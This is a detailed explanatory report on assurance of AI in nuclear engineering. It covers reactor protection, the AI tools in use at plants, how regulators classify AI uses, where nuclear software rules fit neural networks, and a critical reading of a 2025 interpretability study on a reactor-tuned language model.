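# Auditable and robust AI for nuclear science and engineering: what safety assurance demands beyond interpretability

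## Where is AI used in nuclear work, and when does its failure matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in the nuclear industry means software that learns from data to do work that engineers, inspectors or operators would otherwise do. In 2026 most of it searches documents, some monitors equipment, and a few projects aim to run a reactor. Nuclear safety depends on evidence that outsiders can check, and learned software is hard to check because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Some researchers hope to build trust in it by examining the models' internal workings to trace how they reach their outputs. How much that would help depends on what keeps a reactor safe and what the software does there.

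### Control and protection in a reactor

A power reactor makes heat by fission, and the heat raises steam that drives a turbine. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Power holds steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Operators and automatic controllers keep it steady by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in pressurised water reactors also by changing the amount of boron, another absorber, in the cooling water. A small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which slows the process enough for machinery to control it.

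The protection system is separate equipment whose only task is to shut the reactor down when neutron level, pressure, coolant flow or other readings cross set limits. When enough of its independent channels agree (two out of four is a common arrangement), it drops the rods into the core, which is called a trip, or scram. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, some 6 or 7% of full power at first, so pumps have to keep water moving.

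### Written rules and learned behaviour

A protection limit is a rule written by a person, such as one that trips the reactor if the pressure exceeds a set value, and an engineer can read and test it. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) point out in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that reactor operators can even memorise the logic circuits and readily notice when one malfunctions.

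A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and contains no such line. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = f(Wx + b), where W and b hold adjustable numbers called weights and f is a simple, fixed nonlinear function. The next layer then does the same to y. During training, a program measures the error L between the network's output and the wanted output, then moves every weight w in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After enough repetitions, the network fits its examples. The weights also determine its response to an input unlike any of those examples, but no designer chose that response.

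A language model is a large neural network that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised collection of texts, such as reactor manuals, which shifts its weights towards that subject. Many nuclear products instead leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and the language model writes an answer from them. When such an answer is wrong, an engineer can at least look up the passages, which isn't possible when the error comes from the weights.

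### Five properties that come apart

Consider an assistant that answers engineers' questions about a cooling pump, for instance how much vibration the pump tolerates before someone must stop it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Suppose a plant's AI assistant gives a wrong vibration figure for a pump. Researchers might trace the answer to a few internal parts of the model that link the pump's name to a number. Even so, the number could come from a superseded manual, a misspelt pump label could cause a wrong answer, and the plant might keep no record of who asked. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct and check what a system did, with which data and version, and who approved it. With a full log, an inspector could find the wrong figure a year later and list everyone who received it, even if no one could explain why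 the model produced it.

Robustness is another distinct property, the ability to keep working acceptably when inputs are noisy, faulty, unfamiliar or tampered with. An assistant that finds the right figure despite a garbled question and a badly scanned page is robust, even if it leaves no record of what it did and nobody understands its inner workings.

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the plant uses the assistant only to locate the right manual, and two engineers must read the original page before anyone touches the pump. Good evidence that crews follow this procedure could justify confidence in that use even if the model is opaque, unlogged and easily confused. If the plant drops the second reading, that confidence is no longer justified, even though the software has not changed. Certification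 is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. A body can certify a system on little evidence, and a well-assured assistant can remain uncertified for years because no body has taken on the job.

### What plants and laboratories use now

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces the main passages. IEEE Spectrum adds, however, that the language models from the two suppliers it covers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". They help with the large amount of paperwork a reactor produces, since a plant documents its response to every problem,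 even a crack in the sidewalk.

The largest of these products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026) announced its release to the North American fleet on 18 August 2026, after a six-month pilot. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, sponsors NIVA, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages the project, according to Austin's (2026) project slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from industry documents, and the other searches records of past events at plants. Atomic Canyon's search models turn each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search can find a relevant event report even if its wording differs from the question's. The training material for these models runs to 53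 million pages, according to NEI Magazine, a trade journal. Answers cite the source record.

NIVA draws its answers from documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists NRC guides and technical reports, INPO standards and EPRI reports, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. Neither list includes live instrument readings, and NIVA has no access to plant controls. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not want that to change. He expects people to stay in plant operations for a very long time because he thinks a machine should not make decisions that could affect them, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese-language summary of the Spectrum report.

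A third part will deal more directly with equipment. Austin said in March 2026 that it would provide AI-assisted plans for degraded components, with work due in the second quarter. By the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. NEI Magazine expects it to suggest likely points of failure and guide staff through a problem, with citations at each step. The magazine also says field tests at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where Atomic Canyon installed an earlier document tool, proved that the software can handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. That claim deserves little weight because the magazine doesn't give an error rate, the number of test questions or who judged the answers.

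Nuclearn, the rival supplier, counts more than 65 US partners. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, adopted Nuclearn's assistant in August 2026, and NEI Magazine (2026) repeats a figure of up to 80% less time spent searching. Developers of new plants also use AI on paperwork. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, told visitors to its Wyoming site in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check plans and designs. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a US Energy Department team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day.

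Sorting condition reports is an older use of AI. Plant staff file these reports for anything out of order, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced people spend tens of hours reading and ranking them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* (2024) describes MIRACLE, a tool Idaho National Laboratory built to do a first sort, as one of more than a dozen AI applications there.

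Inspection also produces a lot of data. A single ultrasonic inspection of the openings in a reactor vessel's upper head yields more than 7 kilometres of data, according to an October 2026 item that appears alongside Nuclear News' *IAEA publishes 2026 World Fusion Outlook*. With a model that flags likely flaws, inspectors would know where to look first. But a network that works on one type of metal weld may fail on another type in different surroundings. The three regulators use this as a hypothetical cautionary example, so it is not evidence that a plant relies on such a model.

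AI for equipment monitoring has reached working plants. In September 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency gave an award to Blue Wave AI Labs and two operators, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, for software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference*. These limits restrict how hard operators can run the fuel, to protect its metal cladding from damage, and good forecasts help operators plan how to run the core. Other monitoring tools lagged behind, such as Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID, which diagnoses equipment faults from sensor data and had not reached a commercial plant by April 2025, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* Regulators are still practicing how to assess AI that monitors a plant in real time. An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project had experts from across the field work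 through a mock safety and security case for such a system and published the outcome in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

Engineers use fast surrogate models in design work. They run a slow physics code many times and train a network on the results, which then gives approximate answers in a fraction of the time. The approximation can be very good within the range of the training runs, but outside it nothing constrains the network to follow the physics. Newspaper accounts can easily make a different technique sound like this one. The University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory have a $906,382 federal grant for AI-enabled prediction of heat flow in nuclear fuel, but the project leader, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, told Cowboy State Daily that its language model will link existing computer models, move data between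 them and catch common errors. The established codes still calculate the physics, so an audit should check whether the language model gave them the right inputs.

### Control by AI: demonstrations and plans

In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network, Steve Saunders counts four US reactors with AI in live use, two of them Constellation's, one Pacific Gas & Electric's and one at Purdue University. These uses differ widely. Constellation's include predictive maintenance and monitoring of core temperatures, while the tool that Communications of the ACM describes at Pacific Gas & Electric's Diablo Canyon searches documents and is meant to cut retrieval from hours to seconds. Saunders quotes a former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, who called an analyst's lack of concern about nuclear AI "dangerous". That judgement hardly fits a document search tool,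 though it may be fair for AI that controls a reactor.

Purdue's reactor test comes closest to AI control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that engineers there had, for the first time in the United States, adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. An ordinary programmed controller can do that, so the test does not by itself put AI in control of a reactor. The three regulators distinguish automation, which follows preset rules, from autonomy, which lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Their example of automation is the protection system.

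So far, this kind of autonomy exists only in plans. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reported in February that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor. Rian Bahran, a US Energy Department official, had already shown slides that included a forecast of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told 404 Media that the forecast was "quite concerning".

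China's plan is more ambitious. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI architecture for ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai. The fuel in an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, so a particle beam supplies the missing neutrons, and fission dies away when the beam stops. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes China Daily's list of the architecture's five layers: shared data infrastructure, world models built on physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". A platform to verify the engineering is still under development, so this is a research programme and no reactor runs on it. The fifth layer would also be the hardest to license, at least if it means software that changes in service, because tests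 of one version would reveal little about later ones.

### The four-region chart

The three regulators sort such uses on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis shows autonomy, from AI that informs a person's decision to AI that acts with little or no human oversight. The vertical axis shows how much a failure could affect safety or security. Regions one and two hold uses whose failure matters little, with advisory tools in region one and autonomous systems in region two. Region three holds advisory tools whose failure could seriously affect safety, such as aids to the design or maintenance of safety systems. Region four holds autonomous systems whose failure could also have serious effects, such as algorithms for control and protection.

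In region three, a person has time to verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. The danger is that nobody notices an error, and the regulators ask for robust verification. In region four, a person may not be able to check the output quickly enough, so either the AI must work or a more dependable component must contain its failure. The chart does not quantify these regions, and the regulators present it as neither a requirement nor guidance.

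They assign few uses themselves. Their two questions, applied to the uses above, give roughly this:

| Use | Region | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Document search (NIVA, Nuclearn) | One | Moves to three when an answer guides work on safety equipment |
| Troubleshooting assistant | One or three | Whether the faulty component belongs to a safety system |
| Sorting condition reports | One | Moves to two if the sorting takes effect without review, and upward if a missed report concerns safety equipment |
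| Weld and vessel inspection | Three | A missed crack can stay hidden until the next inspection |
| Thermal-limit forecasts | One or three | Whether independent measurement would expose a bad forecast in time |
| Surrogate physics models | Three | Applies when the result supports a safety limit; early design studies belong in one |
| AI control of a power reactor | Four | The AI acts before a person can check |

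The same software can sit in two places on the chart, depending on what people do with its output. The left-hand side also relies on people checking that output. The three regulators warn that staff may come to assume the machine is always right and stop checking, even though the procedure still requires it. A tool shared by the whole fleet adds the risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. If NIVA's index held an outdated procedure for a common type of valve, engineers at many plants could make the same mistake in the same month.

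The regulators give an example of hidden consequence from the turbine hall, which most people would place in region one. An operator uses AI to analyse maintenance data from the turbine plant and decide which maintenance items to cut. The turbine is not part of the reactor's safety equipment, but with less maintenance it is more likely to trip unnecessarily. A turbine trip can cause a reactor trip, because the reactor has lost the machine that takes its steam. The protection system therefore has to act more often.

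Each of those extra shutdowns is probably harmless, but together they raise the yearly rate of events in which protection is needed and fails. That rate equals the number of demands per year times the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act correctly when it is called upon. Suppose, for illustration, that a protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. With one demand a year, the plant can expect an unprotected event once in 100,000 years, and three demands a year raise that to once in about 33,000 years with no change to the protection system. A review limited to whether the AI could reach the reactor's controls would have passed this tool.

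## What do nuclear rules already demand of software, and where do they not fit AI?

A neural network that could trip a reactor or set a safety limit would fall under the same rules as any other safety software. The main rules do not forbid learned software, but they require evidence of how a program was developed. Engineers who write programs line by line produce most of that evidence as they work. Training a network produces different evidence, so its developers can easily meet some of the requirements but can hardly meet others.

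### Which rules apply to which software

In the United States, the binding text is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, a set of eighteen quality-assurance criteria from 1970. Its drafters had pumps, welds and concrete in mind, but the criteria cover anything that performs a safety function, including software. The NRC also issues regulatory guides that describe ways to satisfy such rules, but applicants may argue for other ways. Regulatory Guide 1.152, on computers in safety systems, endorses IEEE standard 7-4.3.2 with some exceptions.

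Many other countries, particularly in Europe, use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61226 sorts a plant's functions by their importance to safety. Category A functions, such as the reactor trip, play the main part in stopping a fault from becoming a serious accident, while functions in categories B and C support them or help indirectly. IEC 60880 sets the requirements for category A software, and a less demanding standard, IEC 62138, covers software for categories B and C. In Britain, inspectors use the ONR's Safety Assessment Principles to judge an operator's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

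Most of the AI now in plants falls outside these documents because it is used for search and performs no safety function. But IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 also cover the tools that developers use to write safety software, as the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out. A language model that drafted code for a protection system would count as one of these tools. A reviewer would ask whether it could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether anyone could check its output by other means.

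Some uses of AI have no standard of their own. The regulators give the example of an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. A plant that wanted one would have to collect the standards for control rooms, software and the classification of functions, find where they don't fit, and cover those gaps some other way.

### What a trained network can and cannot supply

Every safety system needs a documented design basis, which records the functions it has to perform, the limits its designers chose and the reasons for those limits. Suppose an accident analysis shows that a vessel stays safe if the reactor trips before the pressure reaches 170 bar, and that the gauges may read up to 2 bar low. The trip setting then has to be 168 bar or less, and anyone can trace that limit back to the analysis. The developers of a neural network can document its purpose, the conditions it is meant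 for and its training data, but they cannot give a similar reason for the exact pressure at which its answer changes, because that point came from the data and the training procedure. The training data therefore take over much of the role of the design basis, so a gap in them is a design flaw.

Requirements also have to be traceable. A reviewer should be able to follow each one through the design to the code that implements it and the test that checks that code. The reviewer should also be able to trace code back to a requirement, because code that serves no requirement does something nobody asked for. Developers of a neural network can link a requirement to training examples and tests, but not to specific weights. No particular weight handles low coolant flow, for example, and any of them may affect it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a model's behaviour by finding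 and testing the internal parts that cause it, hope to restore some of this traceability.

Verification checks that each step of development correctly carries out the step before it, and validation checks that the finished system does what the plant needs. Appendix B requires people other than the original designers to check a design, although they may work for the same organisation. IEEE 7-4.3.2 also puts oversight of the checking in an organisation separate from the developers. Validation works fairly well for a neural network, because an independent team can inspect the data, repeat the training and test the network on cases the developers never saw. Most verification steps cannot be applied, because training goes from data to finished weights with no intermediate design to examine. Independent checkers can also miss the same faults as the developers. If both groups take their cases from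 the same ten plants, neither will notice a fault that occurs only at an eleventh.

Configuration control means fixing, recording and approving every version of a system and every change to it. A network's weights are easy to control this way because they are stored in a file, and a short digital fingerprint of that file reveals whether anyone has altered even one number. But the developers also have to control the training data, the training software and, for an assistant that retrieves documents, the index it searches.

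Changes to AI are harder to manage than changes to other software. When a programmer edits one routine, engineers can work out which other routines depend on it and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so the whole test programme may have to run again. A network can also lose accuracy without being changed, when operating data move away from the data it was trained on. This is called drift, and a replaced pump or a recalibrated sensor could cause it without leaving any trace in the software's version history. The three regulators therefore suggest automatic monitoring after deployment, and they expect AI to need corrective maintenance more often than other software.

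Safety engineers also list the ways each component can fail and, where possible, arrange for failures to end safely. For example, a protection channel that loses power usually counts as a vote to trip, and a timer can catch a program that has frozen. The computer that runs a network can fail in these ways too, but the network can also return a plausible wrong number on time and in the right format, which a timer will not catch. Developers can look for such errors and list those they find, but they cannot know when the list is complete. The regulators expect the causes of such errors to be hard to determine, since they do not consider it feasible at present to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs.

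Nuclear rules require diversity to guard against common-cause failure. Four channels with separate sensors protect a plant against a broken sensor, but if all four run the same program, they share its mistakes. Nuclear designers therefore add protection that uses different equipment or a different principle. Four copies of one neural network would give the same wrong answer to the same readings. Several networks with different structures might do better, but if they learned from the same records, they could still fail on the same inputs, and someone would have to measure how often they fail together. A network is more useful for diversity when paired with a conventional system, because the two have so little in common.

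### Britain's two legs

For computer-based safety systems, the UK principles divide much of this into two legs. Developers must show "production excellence", meaning good design practice under accepted standards, a quality-assurance programme and tests of every function. People independent of the supplier then carry out "confidence-building measures", including a thorough examination of the finished software and an independent assessment of the tests. The operator must compensate for any weaknesses in the production leg.

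Sizewell B, the pressurised water reactor that joined the British grid in 1995, shows how thorough independent assessment of software can be. Analysts examined the source code of its protection software with mathematical tools, and they compared the contents of the memory chips with that code to make sure that the plant was running what they had examined. Most of this would also work for a neural network. The comparison would confirm that the weights in the plant's computer were the tested ones, and the source code analysis would confirm that the program multiplied and added correctly. Neither would show whether the network behaves safely, because its behaviour depends on the weights and the analysts would have no specification to compare them with.

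The production leg also has a gap, because the nuclear industry has no accepted standard for training a neural network to a safety grade. One leg can compensate for the other if it is strong enough, but with a neural network both could be weak because nobody designed the behaviour that needs checking.

### The US gap assessment

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a contract research organisation in Texas, did the analysis and published it in October 2024. According to the NRC, it covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. NEI Magazine reports that SwRI asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI. SwRI found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

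| Category | What the guides assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A person performs a task that AI might do |
| Special computations | Too little guidance for evaluating a calculation by AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunction, fail-safe behaviour and cybersecurity |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Control rooms need clean air and low radiation for people; with no one there, the aim might shift to protecting equipment |
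| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | People do the checking; this category has the most guides |
| Software for safety-related uses | Adequate for AI as for other software, but complementary guidance may be needed |
| Radiation safety support | Certified professionals do work that a language model might assist with or take over |
| Training and human factors | Unclear whether operators should train on functions that AI controls, or have a switch to take over |

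Most of these gaps concern who does the work. The regulations are looser than the guides, since most require an action without saying that a person must perform it. They also tend to leave the method of calculation open. The two exceptions are the regulations on emergency core cooling and on fracture toughness, the resistance of steel to cracking, which call for physics-based models with particular attributes. A surrogate network trained on a physics code would not meet that description merely by being accurate.

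Dennis's 2025 slides, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, list six recommendations from SwRI. Four propose new guidance on data quality; systematic tests and documentation that cover rare events; fail-safe design and detection in safety systems; and tests and documentation for computations and predictions. The other two are to examine other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot programme on a technology the industry is likely to use. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models. At that workshop, industry representatives asked for regulatory sandboxes in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses together.

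The NRC summarizes the assessment by calling its current framework "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI, but an applicant may still be unable to produce the evidence the rules require. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads work on its AI plan, made a similar distinction in February 2025. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, he called the regulations flexible enough but said matters become "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify a system's explainability and interpretability.

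The software row of the table needs the same caution. SwRI judged the guides on software development adequate for AI, but a month earlier the three regulators had written that the standards for designing and substantiating nuclear AI do not give sufficient assurance where the consequences of failure are high. Both can be right, because controlling versions, keeping records and testing thoroughly is sound advice for a network, yet a developer could follow all of it and still not know how the network will behave in a rare accident.

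### Guidance or new rules?

An NRC staff working group took up the assessment, and Dennis presented its conclusions on 24 September 2025. The group compared nine ways to proceed and preferred five:

- a technical report in the agency's NUREG series
- a research information letter, which passes research results to the offices that review applications
- interim staff guidance, which tells reviewers what to do until something permanent replaces it
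- a desk guide for staff
- a single regulatory guide for AI in general

It ranked four options lower: revising the existing guides one at a time, relying on consensus AI standards, leaving everything as it is, and writing new regulations. It based this ranking on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector. The gap assessment also supports the low rank of consensus AI standards, since it found that standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps. NEI Magazine adds that these standards typically cover ethics, safety and transparency, and are difficult to turn into practical guidance.

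None of the preferred documents would bind an applicant as a regulation does. They are quicker to write and easier to correct than regulations, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but they give applicants no firm target. The group acknowledged part of this problem, noting that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. It recommended a phased approach, in which each subject area starts with the uses it already knows and picks the type of document that fits. For example, a desk guide might help inspectors but would not help anyone write a cybersecurity plan.

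The NRC has also rehearsed a review of an AI application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for PRO-AID, Argonne's fault-diagnosis software, used on the system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. PRO-AID compares sensor readings with a physics model calibrated on training data, then ranks the possible faults by probability. An Argonne team prepared the application and a team at Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The evaluators started by grading performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability on a readiness checklist with four levels, from unaddressed to comprehensive.

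The reviewers then requested more information. They asked how the team had divided its data between training, tuning and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when a faulty sensor dropped out. Several questions concerned decisions at the plant, such as where to set the detection threshold and how to tell when the model needs recalibrating. The exercise showed that existing review methods can produce sensible questions about AI. It was also a relatively easy test, because reviewers could ask how the team had verified the physics-based parts, which a network that learned everything from data would not have. The team left for future work the task of deriving the accuracy an AI component needs from its effect on the safety of the whole system.

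### The missing failure probability

A safety analyst would want that accuracy expressed as a probability of failure on demand. The 2024 joint paper states, "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". The three regulators conclude that it is difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity.

If an AI component has no defensible failure probability, an analyst has to assume that it always fails in order to calculate how often a plant would need protection and not get it. The component then adds nothing to the claimed level of safety.

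The regulators also consider testing insufficient on its own. Software has more possible internal states as it becomes more complex, and in the regulators' view most AI systems have so many that testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety. For a simple trip program that checks the pressure against one limit, a tester who has read the code can try values just below and just above the limit and reasonably infer the rest. A neural network has no such line of code to read, so right answers at 150 and 152 bar do not guarantee a right answer at 151, especially when other readings are unusual.

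Taken literally, the statement about failure probability is too strong. Anyone can run a frozen network on thousands of recorded cases and calculate its error rate, which holds for similar cases in roughly the same proportions. But protection systems exist for events that almost never happen, so plants have few records of them, and simulated events are only as realistic as the simulator. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no one has a method the regulators would accept for estimating failure probability in rare events at a working plant.

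They do not appear to have changed that position. The NRC's overview of its AI work, updated on 5 November 2026, still presented the joint paper without correction. NRC researchers are still working on the underlying problem. In May, *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) listed reliability, along with autonomy and explainability, as part of a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components, which have no moving parts.

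At the meeting where Iyengar spoke, a slide by Giancarlo Lenci of Metroscope, a diagnostics company, advertised "90% reliability" for software that finds faults in steam cycles. The software relies on a physics-based model, the slide gives no test conditions, and a protection system's failure rate must be thousands of times lower than 10%, so this is not a counterexample.

### Where guidance stands in December 2026

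The NRC has produced research on AI but, as of its November overview, had no regulatory guide dedicated to it. The most practical of the recent reports is a February 2026 study on how closely to examine condition monitoring. Iyengar lists its four factors: how much the equipment matters to risk; whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts; what a wrong output could cause; and whether the method is proven or novel. The NRC's May 2025 assessment of digital twins, which are virtual models of equipment that use live data, is more general. It recommends dealing rigorously with uncertainties in sensor data and model predictions through verification and validation.

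In May 2026 the NRC was still planning a contract to inventory the AI that plants use or intend to use, compare its cybersecurity risks with Regulatory Guide 5.71, and draft a framework for assessing it, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). The mock review team presented a draft report on 12 March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

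When officials spoke at the US NRC's September 2026 workshop, the agency's refreshed AI strategy was due within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. In early November, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page (an executive order's term for AI) still listed the September 2025 plan as the latest. The new strategy will probably offer applicants little, because the 2025 plan, Flanders, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, covers the agency's own use of AI, and officials described the goals for its successor mainly as less paperwork and faster searches for staff. On AI in plants, Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said that the agency needs to understand what a system does, the evidence and "how it could fail".

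The NRC is rewriting many of its other rules under Executive Order 14300, which directed what Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a wholesale revision. The agency published a proposal of more than 550 pages in July and expected to finish it in December, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*. At the last of three public meetings, staff discussed licence durations, emergency planning and decommissioning funds. Anyone planning to license AI would still do well to check the final text for changes to the quality criteria.

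One rule change that is already final could indirectly affect AI. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported in October 2026 that commercial reactor license applicants may now use test data from reactor demonstrations by the Energy and Defense Departments. If one of those reactors used an AI controller, the controller's records might become part of a commercial application. The NRC says it will still review each case independently, but it will have fewer experienced staff to do so. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff who had left were the most senior.

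Britain is revising its Safety Assessment Principles. The ONR consulted on the changes from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026). The notice does not mention AI, so the two-leg approach and the joint paper remain the best indication of what a British inspector would expect. For Canada, the joint paper's annex lists the national regulator's general document on reactor design, a cybersecurity standard and a study of emerging digital technologies. The three regulators warn that each may want its own assessment, so approval in one country would not guarantee approval in the others.

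International work on AI in the nuclear field still consists mostly of sharing experience. The NRC and its French and German counterparts are writing a method for using language software in regulators' own work, such as sorting event reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency's network on innovation for operating plants has a working group on AI, and Dennis shows that the group contributes to publications and webinars. The agency's safety guide on instrumentation and control dates from 2016. The IEC's nuclear experts published a technical report on AI applications in 2023, but IEC technical reports set no requirements. In 2024 the three regulators thought standards specific to nuclear AI were unlikely in the near future, and they advised developers to start from existing nuclear standards in the meantime.

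## What did the study of a reactor-trained language model show?

In 2025 Yoon Pyo Lee, a nuclear engineering researcher, tried to trace a language model's answers to its inner workings, which was part of what the three regulators had thought infeasible a year earlier. He used a small model fine-tuned on boiling water reactors, in which water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. He found the internal parts that fine-tuning had changed most, switched them off and measured how much worse the answers became. He called the work a foundational step towards "auditable and robust AI systems". However, the answers got only slightly worse, and the experiment gives little support to the roles he assigned to individual parts.

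### Adapting the model

Lee fine-tuned Gemma-3-1b-it, an open Google model with about a billion weights. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote 1,304 question-and-answer pairs from official documents. Lee used 80% of them for fine-tuning and the other 260 or so for evaluation. Since GPT-4o wrote the answers in both groups, a model that only picked up GPT-4o's phrasing and typical answer length would score better, even if it learned nothing about reactors.

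He fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where A and B are thin matrices whose shared dimension r is called the rank, and α is a fixed scaling number. Lee set r to 8 and α to 16, so the correction is 2BA. Because of the low rank, the correction can shift a layer's output in only eight independent directions. It is also cheap. One of Gemma's larger matrices measures 1,152 by 6,912 and holds about 8 million weights, while its A and B together hold 64,512. Lee applied such corrections to seven matrices in each layer and went through the training pairs twice in groups of eight, about 260 small updates in all.

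### Choosing six neurons

A neuron, in a language model, is one number in a layer's calculation, and its activation is the value that number takes for a given piece of text. Lee ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the evaluation questions and, for each neuron in the last layer's feed-forward block, computed

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

He ranked the neurons by the size of Δ and kept the top six, because the curve flattened at about that point. Five had risen (#1086, #560, #1066, #176 and #890) and one had fallen (#941).

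Lee chose the last layer in advance because it is closest to the output, where he expected the clearest signal. Looking at one layer also avoided a search through thousands of neurons, some of which would stand out by chance. That is a reasonable precaution, but fine-tuning altered all 26 layers, and a neuron in the last one can change simply because it receives different numbers from the layers below. The average can also hide a neuron that matters. If fine-tuning raises a neuron's activation sharply on questions about pumps and lowers it as much on questions about valves, Δ is close to zero and the neuron is not selected.

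The six neurons may not be neurons in the usual sense. According to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, each feed-forward block expands its input to 6,912 inner neurons and then condenses them into 1,152 output channels. Lee says he intercepted the block's output, and all six of his neuron numbers are below 1,152. If he had picked six inner neurons at random, the chance of that would be about 1 in 47,000. He was therefore probably studying output channels, each of which blends contributions from thousands of inner neurons and so is less likely to have a single clear meaning. Output channels can also be negative, so a fall in the average for #941 might mean a stronger push in the negative direction, in which case "suppressed" would be the wrong word.

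### Silencing and scoring

Lee's program silenced a neuron by setting its value to zero while the model was answering, without changing any weights. If the answers change, the neuron had some causal effect on them, which a correlation between activation and topic could not establish. But if a neuron's value normally hovers around 5, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that. Other researchers substitute the neuron's average value or its value on a different input, and the measured damage depends on the method.

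Lee scored the answers with BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of an answer's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a reference answer. With p₁ to p₄ as the four proportions,

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference and equals 1 for longer ones. The score runs from 0 to 1.

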